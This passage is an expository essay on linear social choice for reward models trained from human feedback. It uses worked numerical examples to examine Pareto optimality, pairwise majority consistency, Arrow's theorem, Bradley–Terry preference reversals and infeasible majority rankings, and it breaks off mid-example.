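# Pareto Optimality, Pairwise Majority Consistency and Arrow's Theorem in Linear Social Choice

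## The linear model, the axioms and the two questions

Social choice theory studies how to combine the preferences of several people into one collective preference. Usually, each voter ranks the candidates from best to worst, and a rule turns these rankings into a winner or a single collective ranking. In the classical theory, the candidates are just names, and voters may rank them in any order. Linear social choice is a recent branch in which the candidates have measurable features, and every ranking, including the collective one, must order the candidates by a weighted sum of those features.

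Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) introduced the model in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model (a function that gives each response a number) to those comparisons, then tune the language model toward responses with high reward. The common fitting method is suited to annotators who disagree only because they misjudge a shared truth. When people disagree because they hold different values, Ge and colleagues argue, it makes more sense to follow voting theorists, who write down properties that a reasonable rule should have, called axioms, and check which rules have them. They judged rules mainly by two axioms, Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, and found that the common method fails both.

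The first question is whether Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency should be the standard, given that other reasonable axioms may conflict with them. The second is whether Arrow's impossibility theorem, the best-known negative result in classical social choice theory, still holds when preferences are linear.

### Candidates, weights and feasible rankings

Each candidate c has a feature vector x_c, a list of d numbers. A parameter vector θ is a list of d weights, one for each feature, and the reward of the candidate under θ is the inner product

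r_θ(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩ = θ₁x_c₁ + … + θ_d x_c_d.

Each θ produces a ranking of the candidates by reward, highest first. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, gave the example of an art judge who ranks paintings by a weighted average of their attributes. Suppose one painting scores 3 for colour and 1 for composition, and another scores 1 and 4. A judge with weights (2, 1) gives them 7 and 6 and prefers the first, while a judge with weights (1, 2) gives them 5 and 9 and prefers the second. In the language-model setting, a candidate is a prompt together with a response, and its features are the numbers that a fixed neural network computes to represent it.

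A weight vector θ ranks candidate a above candidate b if ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ is positive, and below b if it is negative. The weight vectors that tie the two form a hyperplane through the origin, and all weight vectors on the same side of it rank a and b in the same order. The hyperplanes for all pairs divide the space of weights into cone-shaped regions, each corresponding to one ranking. The ranking depends only on the direction of θ. A strict ranking is feasible if some θ produces it without ties. A linear program can check this efficiently by searching for a θ that gives each candidate a reward at least 1 higher than the next candidate in the ranking.

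Each voter has a parameter vector and submits the ranking it produces, so every submitted ranking is feasible. A linear rank aggregation rule takes the profile, which is the list of all submitted rankings, and returns one feasible ranking. It does not use the voters' parameter vectors. The output must be feasible for a practical reason. Voters rank only a small sample of candidates, and the parameter vector that produces a feasible ranking also assigns rewards to candidates that nobody has ranked.

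The mathematics is the same if the voters are not people. For example, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, with each principle supplying its own criterion for comparing responses.

How much the linear model restricts the possible rankings depends on the candidates' features. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the smallest example. Three candidates a, b and c have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, so a weight θ gives them rewards 0, θ and 2θ. A positive θ produces c ≻ b ≻ a (the sign ≻ means "ranks above"), and a negative θ produces a ≻ b ≻ c. No θ produces the other four orders, which all put b first or last.

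With two features, the candidates need not lie on one line. If a is at (0, 0), b at (1, 0) and c at (0, 1), their rewards are 0, θ₁ and θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ can take any values. All six rankings are then possible: the weights (2, 1) produce b ≻ c ≻ a, (1, 2) produce c ≻ b ≻ a, (1, −1) produce b ≻ a ≻ c, (−1, 1) produce c ≻ a ≻ b, (−1, −2) produce a ≻ b ≻ c, and (−2, −1) produce a ≻ c ≻ b. Hollender and Kraiczy note that the same holds for any three candidates that do not lie on one line, because a linear reward function can produce any differences between their rewards. Three candidates that voters can rank in all six orders form a free triple.

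With more candidates the restriction returns. Cover counted the feasible rankings exactly, for points in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). Write Q(m, d) for the number of feasible rankings of m candidates with d features. Adding one more candidate adds m new boundaries, one against each existing candidate, and each new boundary cuts Q(m, d − 1) of the existing regions in two. Hence

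Q(m + 1, d) = Q(m, d) + m · Q(m, d − 1),

starting from two rankings whenever there are two candidates or only one feature. The recurrence yields these counts:

| Candidates | One feature | Two features | Three features | All rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 72 | 120 |
| 10 | 2 | 90 | 1,742 | 3,628,800 |

Every ranking is feasible once the number of features, d, is at least m − 1. For any placement of the candidates, Ge and colleagues cite an upper bound of m^O(d) on the number of feasible rankings. When d is fixed, this bound is polynomial in m, while the total number of rankings, m!, grows faster than any polynomial, so the feasible share shrinks fast as m grows.

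The arrangement of the points determines which rankings are feasible, but not how many. Cover compared two sets of four points in the plane, each of which allows exactly 12 rankings. In the first, the points are the corners of a quadrangle, and suitable weights can put any of them first. In the second, one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. Its reward is a weighted average of theirs, so that candidate can never be ranked first or last.

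### The axioms

Pareto optimality (PO), also called unanimity, requires the output to rank a above b whenever every voter does. For example, if all five annotators prefer a polite reply to a rude one, the polite reply must rank higher. The axiom applies to every pair in the ranking, not only the top place.

A majority ranking agrees with a strict majority of voters on every pair. Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) requires a rule to return the majority ranking if one exists and is feasible. For example, take the free triple above and five voters: two submit a ≻ b ≻ c, two submit c ≻ b ≻ a, and one submits b ≻ a ≻ c. Three of the five prefer b to a, three prefer b to c, and three prefer a to c. The majority ranking is therefore b ≻ a ≻ c, and the rule must return it even though only one voter submitted it.

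A profile has at most one majority ranking, and it has none if voters split evenly on a pair or the majority preferences form a cycle. The words "and is feasible" cover a further case, specific to the linear model, in which a majority ranking exists but no weights produce it.

A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every other candidate in a pairwise majority vote. In the profile just given, it is b. Condorcet consistency requires the output to rank a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one, so b must come first, but a and c can follow in either order. Majority consistency is a weaker condition. It requires the output to rank a candidate first only when more than half of the voters do. No candidate in this profile has more than two first places, so majority consistency doesn't constrain the output.

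The logical relations among these three are easy to get wrong. Condorcet consistency implies majority consistency, because the voters who put a candidate first also prefer it to every rival, and if they are a majority they make it a Condorcet winner. The five-voter profile shows that the converse fails. PMC, however, does not imply Condorcet consistency. Consider four candidates, with enough features to make all 24 rankings feasible, and three voters:

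- a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ e
- a ≻ c ≻ e ≻ b
- e ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a

Candidate a beats each of the others by two votes to one and is the Condorcet winner. But two voters prefer b to c, two prefer c to e, and two prefer e to b. This cycle means there is no majority ranking, so PMC places no condition on the output. PO places none either, because the voters are not unanimous on any pair. A rule can therefore satisfy both axioms and return e ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a, which ranks the favourite of two of the three voters last.

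Nasipuri and colleagues describe Condorcet consistency as a weaker version of PMC. It is weaker in that it fixes only one place in the ranking, but PMC does not imply it. By their own Lemma 1, rewards built to satisfy PO and PMC can violate Condorcet consistency. Condorcet consistency does not imply PMC either, since in the five-voter profile a Condorcet-consistent rule could return b ≻ c ≻ a, which PMC forbids.

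The remaining axioms compare what a rule does on different profiles. Winner monotonicity requires that if the rule ranks a candidate first and a voter then moves that candidate up, the rule still ranks it first. For example, if the rule ranks a first and one voter changes b ≻ a ≻ c to a ≻ b ≻ c, the new output must still have a first. Separability requires that if two groups of voters, such as the day shift and the night shift, each yield the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c, then counting all their votes together also yields a ≻ b ≻ c.

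Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that the collective order of a and b depend only on how each voter orders a and b. If a voter moves c from the bottom of their ranking to the top but still ranks a above b, the collective order of a and b cannot change. The condition is severe because it bars a rule from using the position of c to gauge how strongly the voter prefers a to b.

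A majority-only rule, which voting theorists call a C1 rule, uses only which candidate in each pair a majority prefers. Nobody proposes this restriction as a virtue in itself, but it matters for the axioms because such a rule cannot distinguish a unanimous preference, such as a vote of five to nothing, from a bare majority, such as three to two.

Ge and colleagues describe PO as "a basic requirement" that every standard voting method meets in the classical setting, whereas they say that only some standard methods satisfy PMC. The Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many rivals each beats in a majority vote, satisfies PMC, but the Borda count, which awards points for each place in each voter's ranking, does not. They nonetheless call both PO and PMC their "core axioms", and treat majority consistency and winner monotonicity as additional properties. Hollender and Kraiczy similarly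 call PO a "minimal requirement" for any aggregation method.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow published his theorem in 1951. It concerns rules that turn a profile into a collective comparison of every pair of candidates. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, state it with five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every profile of rankings.
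- Unanimity: if all voters strictly prefer a to b, so does the collective ranking. This is PO.
- IIA, as defined above.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single voter whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others submit.
- Transitivity: if the output has a above b and b above c, it has a above c.

With at least three candidates and at least two voters, no rule satisfies all five, so a transitive rule that accepts every profile and satisfies unanimity and IIA must be a dictatorship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* presents the same result but treats transitivity as part of what a social preference is, so it names only four conditions.

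Majority voting on each pair satisfies every condition except transitivity. In Condorcet's paradox, for example, three voters have the rankings a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ a ≻ b. Two of them prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so the majority preference forms a cycle.

The linear model changes Arrow's setting by requiring both the voters' rankings and the rule's output to be feasible. The first restriction makes Arrow's conditions easier to satisfy because the rule has fewer profiles to handle, but the second makes them harder to satisfy because the rule has fewer rankings to choose from. When three candidates lie on a line, only two rankings are feasible, and majority voting with an odd number of voters satisfies unanimity, IIA, non-dictatorship and transitivity. When the three are not on a line, every ranking is feasible and Arrow's theorem applies directly. Most sets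 of candidates are larger and fall between these two cases, with some free triples and many infeasible rankings, and Arrow's original theorem does not settle whether a rule can satisfy all the conditions there.

### Four tests for a standard

Calling an axiom a gold standard means that violating it counts heavily against a rule, whatever else the rule does well. We can use four tests to check whether an axiom meets this standard.

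1. Acceptance: the standard voting rules satisfy the axiom.
2. Independent support: there is an argument for the axiom that does not rest on the popularity of the rules that satisfy it.
3. Compatibility: the axiom does not conflict with other axioms that are equally compelling.
4. Attainability: some rule in the linear model satisfies the axiom, wherever the candidates lie and whatever the voters submit.

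PO is widely accepted, but PMC is not, since the Borda count, a standard voting rule, violates it. Acceptance alone is weak evidence, however. Classical rules can return any ranking, so an axiom they satisfy easily may greatly restrict a linear rule. Widespread acceptance may also reflect habit, so an axiom needs independent support. The obvious argument for PO is that when every voter ranks a above b, no voter's ranking gives a reason to place b above a. PMC needs an argument that pairwise majorities alone carry the right information, and a supporter of the Borda count will deny that they do.

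Most of the difficulty concerns compatibility. In Arrow's theorem, the main example, each condition has a plausible defence, but they cannot all hold together, and the theorem leaves open which one to give up. Similarly, if PMC and separability conflicted, giving PMC priority would require an argument for ranking it above separability, though the conflict alone would not show that PMC is the axiom to give up.

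The axioms differ in whether a feasible ranking can always satisfy them, a question that does not arise in the classical theory. PO can always be satisfied by copying one voter's ranking, which is feasible and respects every unanimous preference. Majority consistency can also always be satisfied, because if more than half of the voters put a candidate first, their rankings are feasible rankings with that candidate first. Condorcet consistency sometimes cannot be satisfied. Cover's point inside the triangle cannot come first under any weights, even if majorities prefer it to each of the three corners. PMC avoids this problem only because it is defined to apply when the majority ranking is feasible, so how much it requires depends on how often that happens.

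## A Bradley–Terry reward that reverses a unanimous preference

Copying one voter's ranking is enough to satisfy Pareto optimality, but the usual way of fitting a reward model can reverse a preference that every voter shares. Ge and colleagues proved this with a six-candidate example small enough to work through by hand.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each candidate a reward and treats every comparison as a random event. A voter prefers a to b with probability

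σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, so two candidates with equal rewards each win half the time, and a candidate whose reward is 1 higher wins 73% of the time.

Developers fit the model by choosing the rewards that make the observed comparisons most probable. This is the same as minimising the sum of ln(1 + e^(r(loser) − r(winner))) over all comparisons. A comparison adds 0.69 to the sum if the two rewards are equal, 0.31 if the winner's reward is 1 higher, and 1.31 if the loser's is 1 higher.

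Ge and colleagues study a whole family of such methods, which they call loss-based rules. A loss-based rule replaces the logarithm with some function ℓ and minimises

L(θ) = Σ n(a ≻ b) · ℓ(r_θ(b) − r_θ(a)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of candidates and n(a ≻ b) is the number of voters who rank a above b. The output is the ranking that the best θ produces. Sometimes no θ is best. If all voters submit the same ranking, for example, doubling a θ that produces it always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss. In such cases the rule returns a ranking whose weight vectors bring the loss as close as one likes to its lower limit.

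### Which losses fail

Theorem 3.1 of Ge and colleagues concerns nonnegative losses ℓ that meet two conditions:

- ℓ(x) is lower than ℓ(0) for some x.
- ℓ is either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex.

Every linear rank aggregation rule that minimises such a loss fails both PO and PMC.

The first condition excludes losses that are lowest at zero, such as max(0, x). With these, θ = 0 is always optimal, and since it gives every candidate the same reward, it is compatible with every ranking. The second condition covers most losses used in practice, because convex functions are easy to minimise. These include the Bradley–Terry loss, the exponential loss e^x and the hinge loss max(0, 1 + x). The condition also allows a strictly convex loss to rise in both directions from its minimum. For example, (1 + x)² penalises any reward gap between winner and loser that differs from 1.

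A rule fails an axiom if it violates the axiom for some set of candidates and some profile, though it may satisfy the axiom on other profiles. The voters in the theorem submit complete rankings, whereas real annotators compare only a few pairs each. Ge and colleagues point out that complete rankings make the negative result stronger, because the rule fails even when it has all the comparisons.

### Six candidates and three voters

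The example has three main candidates, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0), and a near-copy of each. The copies a′ and b′ lie a small distance ε to the left of the originals, and c′ lies ε to the left of c and δε above it. The table uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/2. Two of the three voters have weights (1, 4), and the third has weights (−1, 0).

| Candidate | Features | Reward for two voters, (1, 4) | Reward for one voter, (−1, 0) | Bradley–Terry reward, (0.42, 0.09) |
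|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The majority's ranking is a ≻ a′ ≻ b ≻ b′ ≻ c′ ≻ c, and the third voter's is c′ ≻ c ≻ b′ ≻ b ≻ a′ ≻ a. The two rankings agree only on c′ ≻ c, so all three voters prefer c′ to c, but the Bradley–Terry reward puts c above c′.

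To see where the weights (0.42, 0.09) come from, we can start with ε = 0, so that each copy coincides with its original. Every comparison among a, b and c then occurs four times, and comparing a candidate with its own copy adds a constant to the loss, so we need only minimise the loss for a, b and c.

Consider one pair, and let t be the gap between the rewards in the majority's favour. The average loss per voter is

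g(t) = (2/3) ln(1 + e^(−t)) + (1/3) ln(1 + e^t),

and its derivative is σ(t) − 2/3. If this were the only pair, the best gap would be the one with σ(t) = 2/3, which is t = ln 2, or about 0.69. The three pairs cannot all have this gap, however, because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two. The optimum is a compromise.

Since c lies at the origin, its reward is zero. Setting the derivatives of the total loss to zero shows that b lies halfway between a and c, and that the reward r of a satisfies

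σ(r/2) + σ(r) = 4/3.

The solution is r ≈ 0.936, since σ(0.468) ≈ 0.615 and σ(0.936) ≈ 0.718. The weights therefore satisfy 2θ₁ + θ₂ ≈ 0.936 and θ₁ + θ₂ ≈ 0.468, so θ ≈ (0.468, 0).

c′ scores higher than c only on the second feature, whose weight is zero. The reward of c′ is −εθ₁ + δεθ₂, which at these weights is −0.468ε. The optimum moves continuously as ε grows from zero, so c′ stays below c for every sufficiently small ε. At ε = 0.1 the optimum is (0.42, 0.09), and c′ would rank above c only if θ₂ were more than twice θ₁.

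The Bradley–Terry rule also violates PMC in this example. Two of the three voters submit the same ranking, so it is the majority ranking, and it is feasible because the weights (1, 4) produce it. The Bradley–Terry rule swaps the last two places in that ranking.

The reward reverses the unanimous preference for any majority short of unanimity, even 99 voters in 100, once ε is small enough. If a share p of the voters is on the majority's side, the right-hand side of the equation becomes 2p, and the second weight is still zero for every p strictly between 1/2 and 1.

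### A slip in the published proof

In the published proof, Ge and colleagues give the majority the weights (1, 1), which do not produce the majority's stated ranking. Under these weights, the reward of c′ is −ε + δε = −(1 − δ)ε, but the proof's footnote omits the minus sign. The proof takes δ below 1, so the reward is negative. These voters would therefore rank c above c′, and the preference for c′ would not be unanimous.

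Nasipuri and colleagues mention in a footnote that the proof contains a correctable error in the value of θ, but they don't give the corrected vector. The weights (1, 2/δ) work because they give c′ the reward −ε + 2ε = ε, which is above zero, and leave the rest of the ranking as stated. With δ = 1/2, these are the weights (1, 4) in the table. Hollender and Kraiczy repeat the incorrect vector (1, 1) when they retell the example.

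The theorem still holds because the loss depends only on the voters' rankings, not on the weights that produce them. Keeping (1, 1) and choosing δ above 1 is a second repair for the Bradley–Terry loss, but it does not work for every loss the theorem covers. With another loss, the second weight at the optimum may be positive, and the proof then needs a small δ to keep c′ below c.

### Disagreement limits the size of the weights

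Hollender and Kraiczy explain the reversal by how disagreement affects the size of θ. When all voters submit the same ranking, θ can grow without limit, because every gap widens in the right direction and the Bradley–Terry loss falls toward zero. When voters disagree about a pair, a wider gap raises the loss from those who rank the pair the other way, and beyond some point this increase exceeds the reduction from the other voters. Disagreement therefore keeps θ finite, much as an explicit limit on its length would.

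Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit to a finite "budget". Comparisons between distant candidates, and those in directions that occur often, have the most influence on how the optimum uses it. In the example, the candidates in the twelve cross-group comparisons are 0.9 to 2.3 apart, while c and c′ are about 0.11 apart. At ε = 0, turning θ far enough to favour c′ would raise the total loss on the twelve comparisons by about 0.05 per voter. Correcting the pair c, c′ would reduce the loss by only about 0.02 at ε = 0.1, and this reduction shrinks as ε does.

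Another example in the paper shows that a limit on θ can cause a reversal even with a single voter. The candidates are x = (1, 0), y = (0, 0) and z = (−0.1, 0.1). The voter has weights (0.5, 1), which give rewards of 0.5, 0 and 0.05 respectively, and so ranks x ≻ z ≻ y. Without a limit, the weights (50, 100) rank all three correctly with almost no loss. If θ must have length 1, the Bradley–Terry optimum is close to (1, 0.05). This widens the gaps between x and the other two candidates but gives z a negative reward, so z falls below y even though the only voter prefers z.

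The explanation also shows that three candidates are too few for a counterexample unless they lie on one line. If they do not, linear rewards are unrestricted, and a finite Bradley–Terry optimum satisfies PO if every voter compares every pair. Hollender and Kraiczy obtain a violation with four candidates by copying only one of the three points.

### Unrestricted and richer rewards

The violation of PO disappears without the restriction to linear functions. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied models of this kind without features, where each candidate's reward can be any number. Ge and colleagues report that the Bradley–Terry model satisfies PO in that setting.

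When every voter compares every pair and each candidate's reward can be set independently, the fitted rewards respect unanimous preferences. A candidate's wins are the sum, over all its rivals, of the share of voters who prefer it to that rival. At the optimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero, which means that each candidate's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A candidate with more predicted wins has a higher reward, so the rewards rank candidates by their actual wins, as the Borda count does. If every voter prefers x to y, then x beats every third candidate at least as often as y does, and it also beats y, so x has more wins and a higher reward.

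In the six-candidate example, c′ has 2.33 wins and c has 1.33. Unrestricted rewards match these totals and put c′ above c. A linear reward with two features has to satisfy only one equation per feature, which requires the differences between predicted and actual wins, each multiplied by the candidate's value for that feature, to add up to zero. At the optimum, the linear model predicts 1.85 wins for c and 1.79 for c′. These predictions are about half a win too high for c and half a win too low for c′, and the two errors nearly cancel in both equations because the candidates' features are nearly the same.

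Noothigattu and colleagues found that these models do not always follow the majority, as PMC requires, even without features. According to Ge and colleagues, those results depend strongly on comparing some pairs more often than others, but the failure can also occur when all pairs are compared equally often. In the example, b′ and c′ both have 2.33 wins, so unrestricted Bradley–Terry rewards tie them, although two of the three voters prefer b′. If the majority's share falls below two thirds, c′ moves above b′.

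Classes such as polynomials and neural networks lie between linear and unrestricted rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy found that these classes are not rich enough to restore PO. Their first theorem covers losses that are strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero. A rule that minimises such a loss over polynomials of any fixed degree fails both PO and PMC, even with only two features and three voters.

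The construction resembles the six-candidate example. Two voters have weights (1, 0), one has weights (0, 1), and the two kinds of voter disagree on every pair except one. Hollender and Kraiczy first let the two candidates in that pair coincide and compute the optimal rewards without restricting the reward function. They then place the other candidates so that the linear function −x − y is the only polynomial of the permitted degree that gives exactly those rewards. Finally, they move one of the coinciding candidates slightly up and to the right, so that every voter prefers it to the other. The optimal polynomial stays close to −x − y, which decreases in that direction, so it gives the preferred candidate the lower reward.

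Their result for neural networks covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They show that for each width of at least two units, PO fails for some finite bound on the network's parameters. They conjecture that similar results hold for networks of any fixed depth and width, and for transformers, the networks behind language models.

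These results depend on whether the reward class or the candidates are chosen first. Hollender and Kraiczy fix the reward class and then choose candidates that make PO fail. A richer class needs more candidates, and their construction uses four for linear functions, eight for degree two and 112 for degree ten. If the candidates are fixed first, polynomials of high enough degree can assign them any rewards, so PO holds again. A language model can produce far more responses than a reward model has parameters, so fixing the reward class first seems the realistic order. It is less clear that real responses would ever lie in such carefully chosen positions.

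### Choosing the comparisons instead

If long and frequent comparisons have too much influence, developers could change the data and keep the reward linear. Hollender and Kraiczy study an idealised case in which the comparisons cover all directions of the feature space uniformly and every difference between two candidates has length 1. They also strengthen PO to require that the fitted reward agree with the voters on every direction they all prefer, including directions that no comparison in the data covers.

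In this setting, PO holds for every loss that is convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at zero, as long as at least two voters have different directions, which guarantees that an optimum exists.

The proof uses the rotational symmetry of the data. Under this symmetry, the loss from one voter depends only on the length of θ and its angle to the voter's weight vector, and it falls as the angle shrinks. Suppose that θ reverses a direction x that all voters prefer. Then one can rotate θ toward x, keeping its length fixed, so that its angle to every voter's weight vector shrinks. This lowers the loss from every voter, so θ was not optimal.

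Without equal lengths, the Bradley–Terry rule can fail PO even when directions are uniform. Hollender and Kraiczy show this with a case in which the length of a comparison varies with its direction, following an ellipse. In the abstract of the conference version, they claimed that uniform coverage restores the axiomatic guarantees in general. In the revised version, they add the condition on lengths and claim only that PO is restored.

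Developers can easily equalise lengths by dividing each difference by its length before they calculate the loss. In the six-candidate example, this alone moves the optimum from (0.42, 0.09) to about (0.27, 1.14), which produces the majority's exact ranking, with c′ above c. But if a and b each have many near-copies in a horizontal row, the comparisons between the copies outnumber the rest. The optimum then approaches (0.69, 0.25), and the reversal returns even with equal lengths. To correct the balance of directions, developers would have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons a finite sample would need.

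PMC fails even with uniform directions and equal lengths. Suppose slightly more than half of the voters have weights (1, 0) and the rest have (0, 1). Applied to all directions, PMC requires the output to point exactly along (1, 0), and to jump to (0, 1) if the majority changes sides. But the optimum of a strictly convex loss changes continuously with the groups' shares. It lies on the diagonal between the two weight vectors when the groups are equal, so it stays close to the diagonal when they are nearly equal. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this counts against the rule, since a compromise between two groups of nearly equal size may be preferable in many applications.

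### Whether the reversal matters

One reason to dismiss the violation is that the two candidates are nearly identical. The fitted rewards of c and c′ differ by 0.04, so the model predicts that a voter will choose c′ over c 49% of the time. A language model tuned toward high rewards would hardly distinguish between them. The reversal also leaves the top of the ranking unchanged. A rule that weighs thousands of comparisons will get some close pairs wrong, and an axiom that treats tiny errors like large ones may be too strict.

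One answer is that candidates with similar features are not necessarily similar to the voters. Voters with weights (1, 4) and (1, 1000) have the same ranking, and both see a gap of 1 between a and b. But the gap between c′ and c is only 0.1 for the first voter and almost 50 for the second. Since the rule uses only rankings, it treats them identically and reverses the preference in both cases.

A stronger answer is that a linear preference between two candidates depends only on the direction of the difference between them, as Hollender and Kraiczy observe. A reward that reverses the voters' shared preference between two close candidates therefore also reverses it for every distant pair whose difference has the same direction. Suppose the fitted model later scores a new response at (−10, 5), which lies in the same direction from c as c′ but a hundred times farther away. Voters with weights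 (1, 4) and voters with weights (−1, 0) both give it a reward of 10, against 0 for c. The fitted model gives it about −3.8 and predicts that only 2% of voters would prefer it to c. If the voters' weights are those in the table, the fitted reward reverses their shared preference in about 85% of the directions on which they agree.

The objector can reply that such distant responses may never occur. If they were common, they would probably appear in the training comparisons too, where the distance between them would give them a large influence on θ. How serious the reversal is then depends on whether the reward model later has to score responses that differ in ways the comparisons rarely covered. That risk is hard to dismiss in advance, because developers use reward models on responses that nobody has compared, and tuning a language model toward high reward can change the kind of response it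 produces.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often reversals occur in a real dataset, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. In samples of 500 questions, with 768 features per statement, a linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. A linear reward fitted with a method designed to respect the axioms reversed only 0.44% of the unanimous preferences, so most of the Bradley–Terry reversals of unanimous preferences were avoidable with the same features. These percentages count every reversed pair equally, however close the two statements are, so they don't measure how many reversals would matter to the people who ranked the statements.

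## A majority ranking that no linear reward can produce

One way to avoid the reversals of Bradley–Terry fitting is to follow the majority on each pair of candidates, regardless of its size. In the linear model this can fail even when the majority preferences contain no cycle, because there may be no weights that produce the majority ranking.

### Seven candidates and three voters

Ge and colleagues give an example with three features. Six candidates lie at the unit vectors and their negatives, and the seventh, a*, lies at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). The table shows the rewards that three voters give the candidates.

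| Candidate | Features | Voter 1, (1, 0.2, 0.1) | Voter 2, (0.2, 1, 0.1) | Voter 3, (0.2, 0.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a* | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| c₁⁺ | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| c₂⁺ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| c₃⁺ | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| c₁⁻ | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| c₂⁻ | (0, −1, 0) | −0.2 | −1 | −0.1 |
| c₃⁻ | (0, 0, −1) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 |

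Each voter puts a different plus candidate first and a* second. So a* beats each plus candidate by two votes to one and each minus candidate by three to none, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Voters 1 and 3 prefer c₁⁺ to c₂⁺, while voters 1 and 2 prefer both c₁⁺ and c₂⁺ to c₃⁺. Every voter prefers every plus candidate to every minus candidate, and the minus candidates come in the reverse order of the plus candidates. The majority ranking is therefore

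a* ≻ c₁⁺ ≻ c₂⁺ ≻ c₃⁺ ≻ c₃⁻ ≻ c₂⁻ ≻ c₁⁻.

No weights produce it, because a* lies inside the convex hull of the other candidates, which means that its features are a weighted average of theirs:

a* = (3/8)c₁⁺ + (1/4)c₂⁺ + (1/4)c₃⁺ + (1/8)c₁⁻.

Under any θ, the reward of a* is the same average of those four rewards, so a* can never come first, just like Cover's point inside the triangle.

Nasipuri and colleagues give a general test for this kind of failure. Each majority preference of a over b gets a nonnegative weight μ_ab, and the vectors μ_ab(x_a − x_b) are added up. If some choice of weights, not all zero, makes the sum zero, no θ can satisfy all the majority preferences. Such a θ would make every reward gap positive, so the weighted gaps would have a positive sum, but that sum has to be zero. The converse follows from Gordan's theorem, a classical result on linear inequalities. If no such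 weights exist, some θ satisfies every preference. In the example, the weights are 3/8, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 on the wins of a* over the four candidates in the average.

A majority cycle fails the same test wherever the candidates lie, because equal numbers around the cycle cancel. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes two obstacles. Features may be too poor to express a ranking, and pooled preferences may be cyclic, in which case no reward function of any kind fits them. Better features remove only the first obstacle. The seven-candidate example has no cycle, and six suitable features instead of three would make every ranking of the candidates feasible.

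Four candidates are enough for an infeasible majority ranking. Place p at (0, 0), a at (1, 0), b at (0, 1) and c at (−1, −1), and take three voters:

- Weights (3, −1) produce a ≻ p ≻ b ≻ c.
- Weights (−1, 3) produce b ≻ p ≻ a ≻ c.
- Weights (−1, −2) produce c ≻ p ≻ a ≻ b.

The majority ranking is p ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c. But p always has reward zero, and the rewards of a, b and c add up to zero, so no linear reward can rank p first. With only three candidates, every majority ranking is feasible. If the candidates do not lie on a line, all six rankings are feasible, and if they do, any majority ranking is one that most voters submitted.

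### Consequences for the majority axioms

No linear rule satisfies Condorcet consistency in its usual form. On either profile above, the axiom requires an output that no linear reward can produce, so violating it there is not a flaw in the rule. Nasipuri and colleagues satisfy the axiom by adding a separate correction to each candidate's reward, which makes the reward nonlinear.

The words "and is feasible" in the definition of PMC avoid the problem by limiting the requirement to majority rankings that a linear reward can produce. Hollender and Kraiczy omit these words, and no linear rule could satisfy their version of PMC either. Their negative results hold even with the words included, because more than half of the voters in their examples submit the majority ranking, which is therefore feasible.

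PMC requires a rule to return the majority ranking when that ranking is feasible, but when it is infeasible, PMC gives no preference to the closest feasible ranking. In the four-candidate example, the majority ranking is infeasible, so PMC does not constrain the rule. PO does not either, since the voters are not unanimous on any pair. A rule that satisfies both axioms may therefore return any of the 12 feasible rankings, including a ≻ p ≻ b ≻ c, which reverses one majority preference, and c ≻ b ≻ p ≻ a, which reverses five of the six.

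A similar clause might seem to rescue Condorcet consistency: a Condorcet winner must come first whenever some weights put it first. This version conflicts with PO. To see why, give the four candidates a third feature, equal to 2 for p and 0 for the others, and add a fifth candidate c′ at (−1, −1, 1). Give each voter a third weight of −0.1. The rankings become

- a ≻ p ≻ b ≻ c ≻ c′,
- b ≻ p ≻ a ≻ c ≻ c′,
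- c ≻ c′ ≻ p ≻ a ≻ b.

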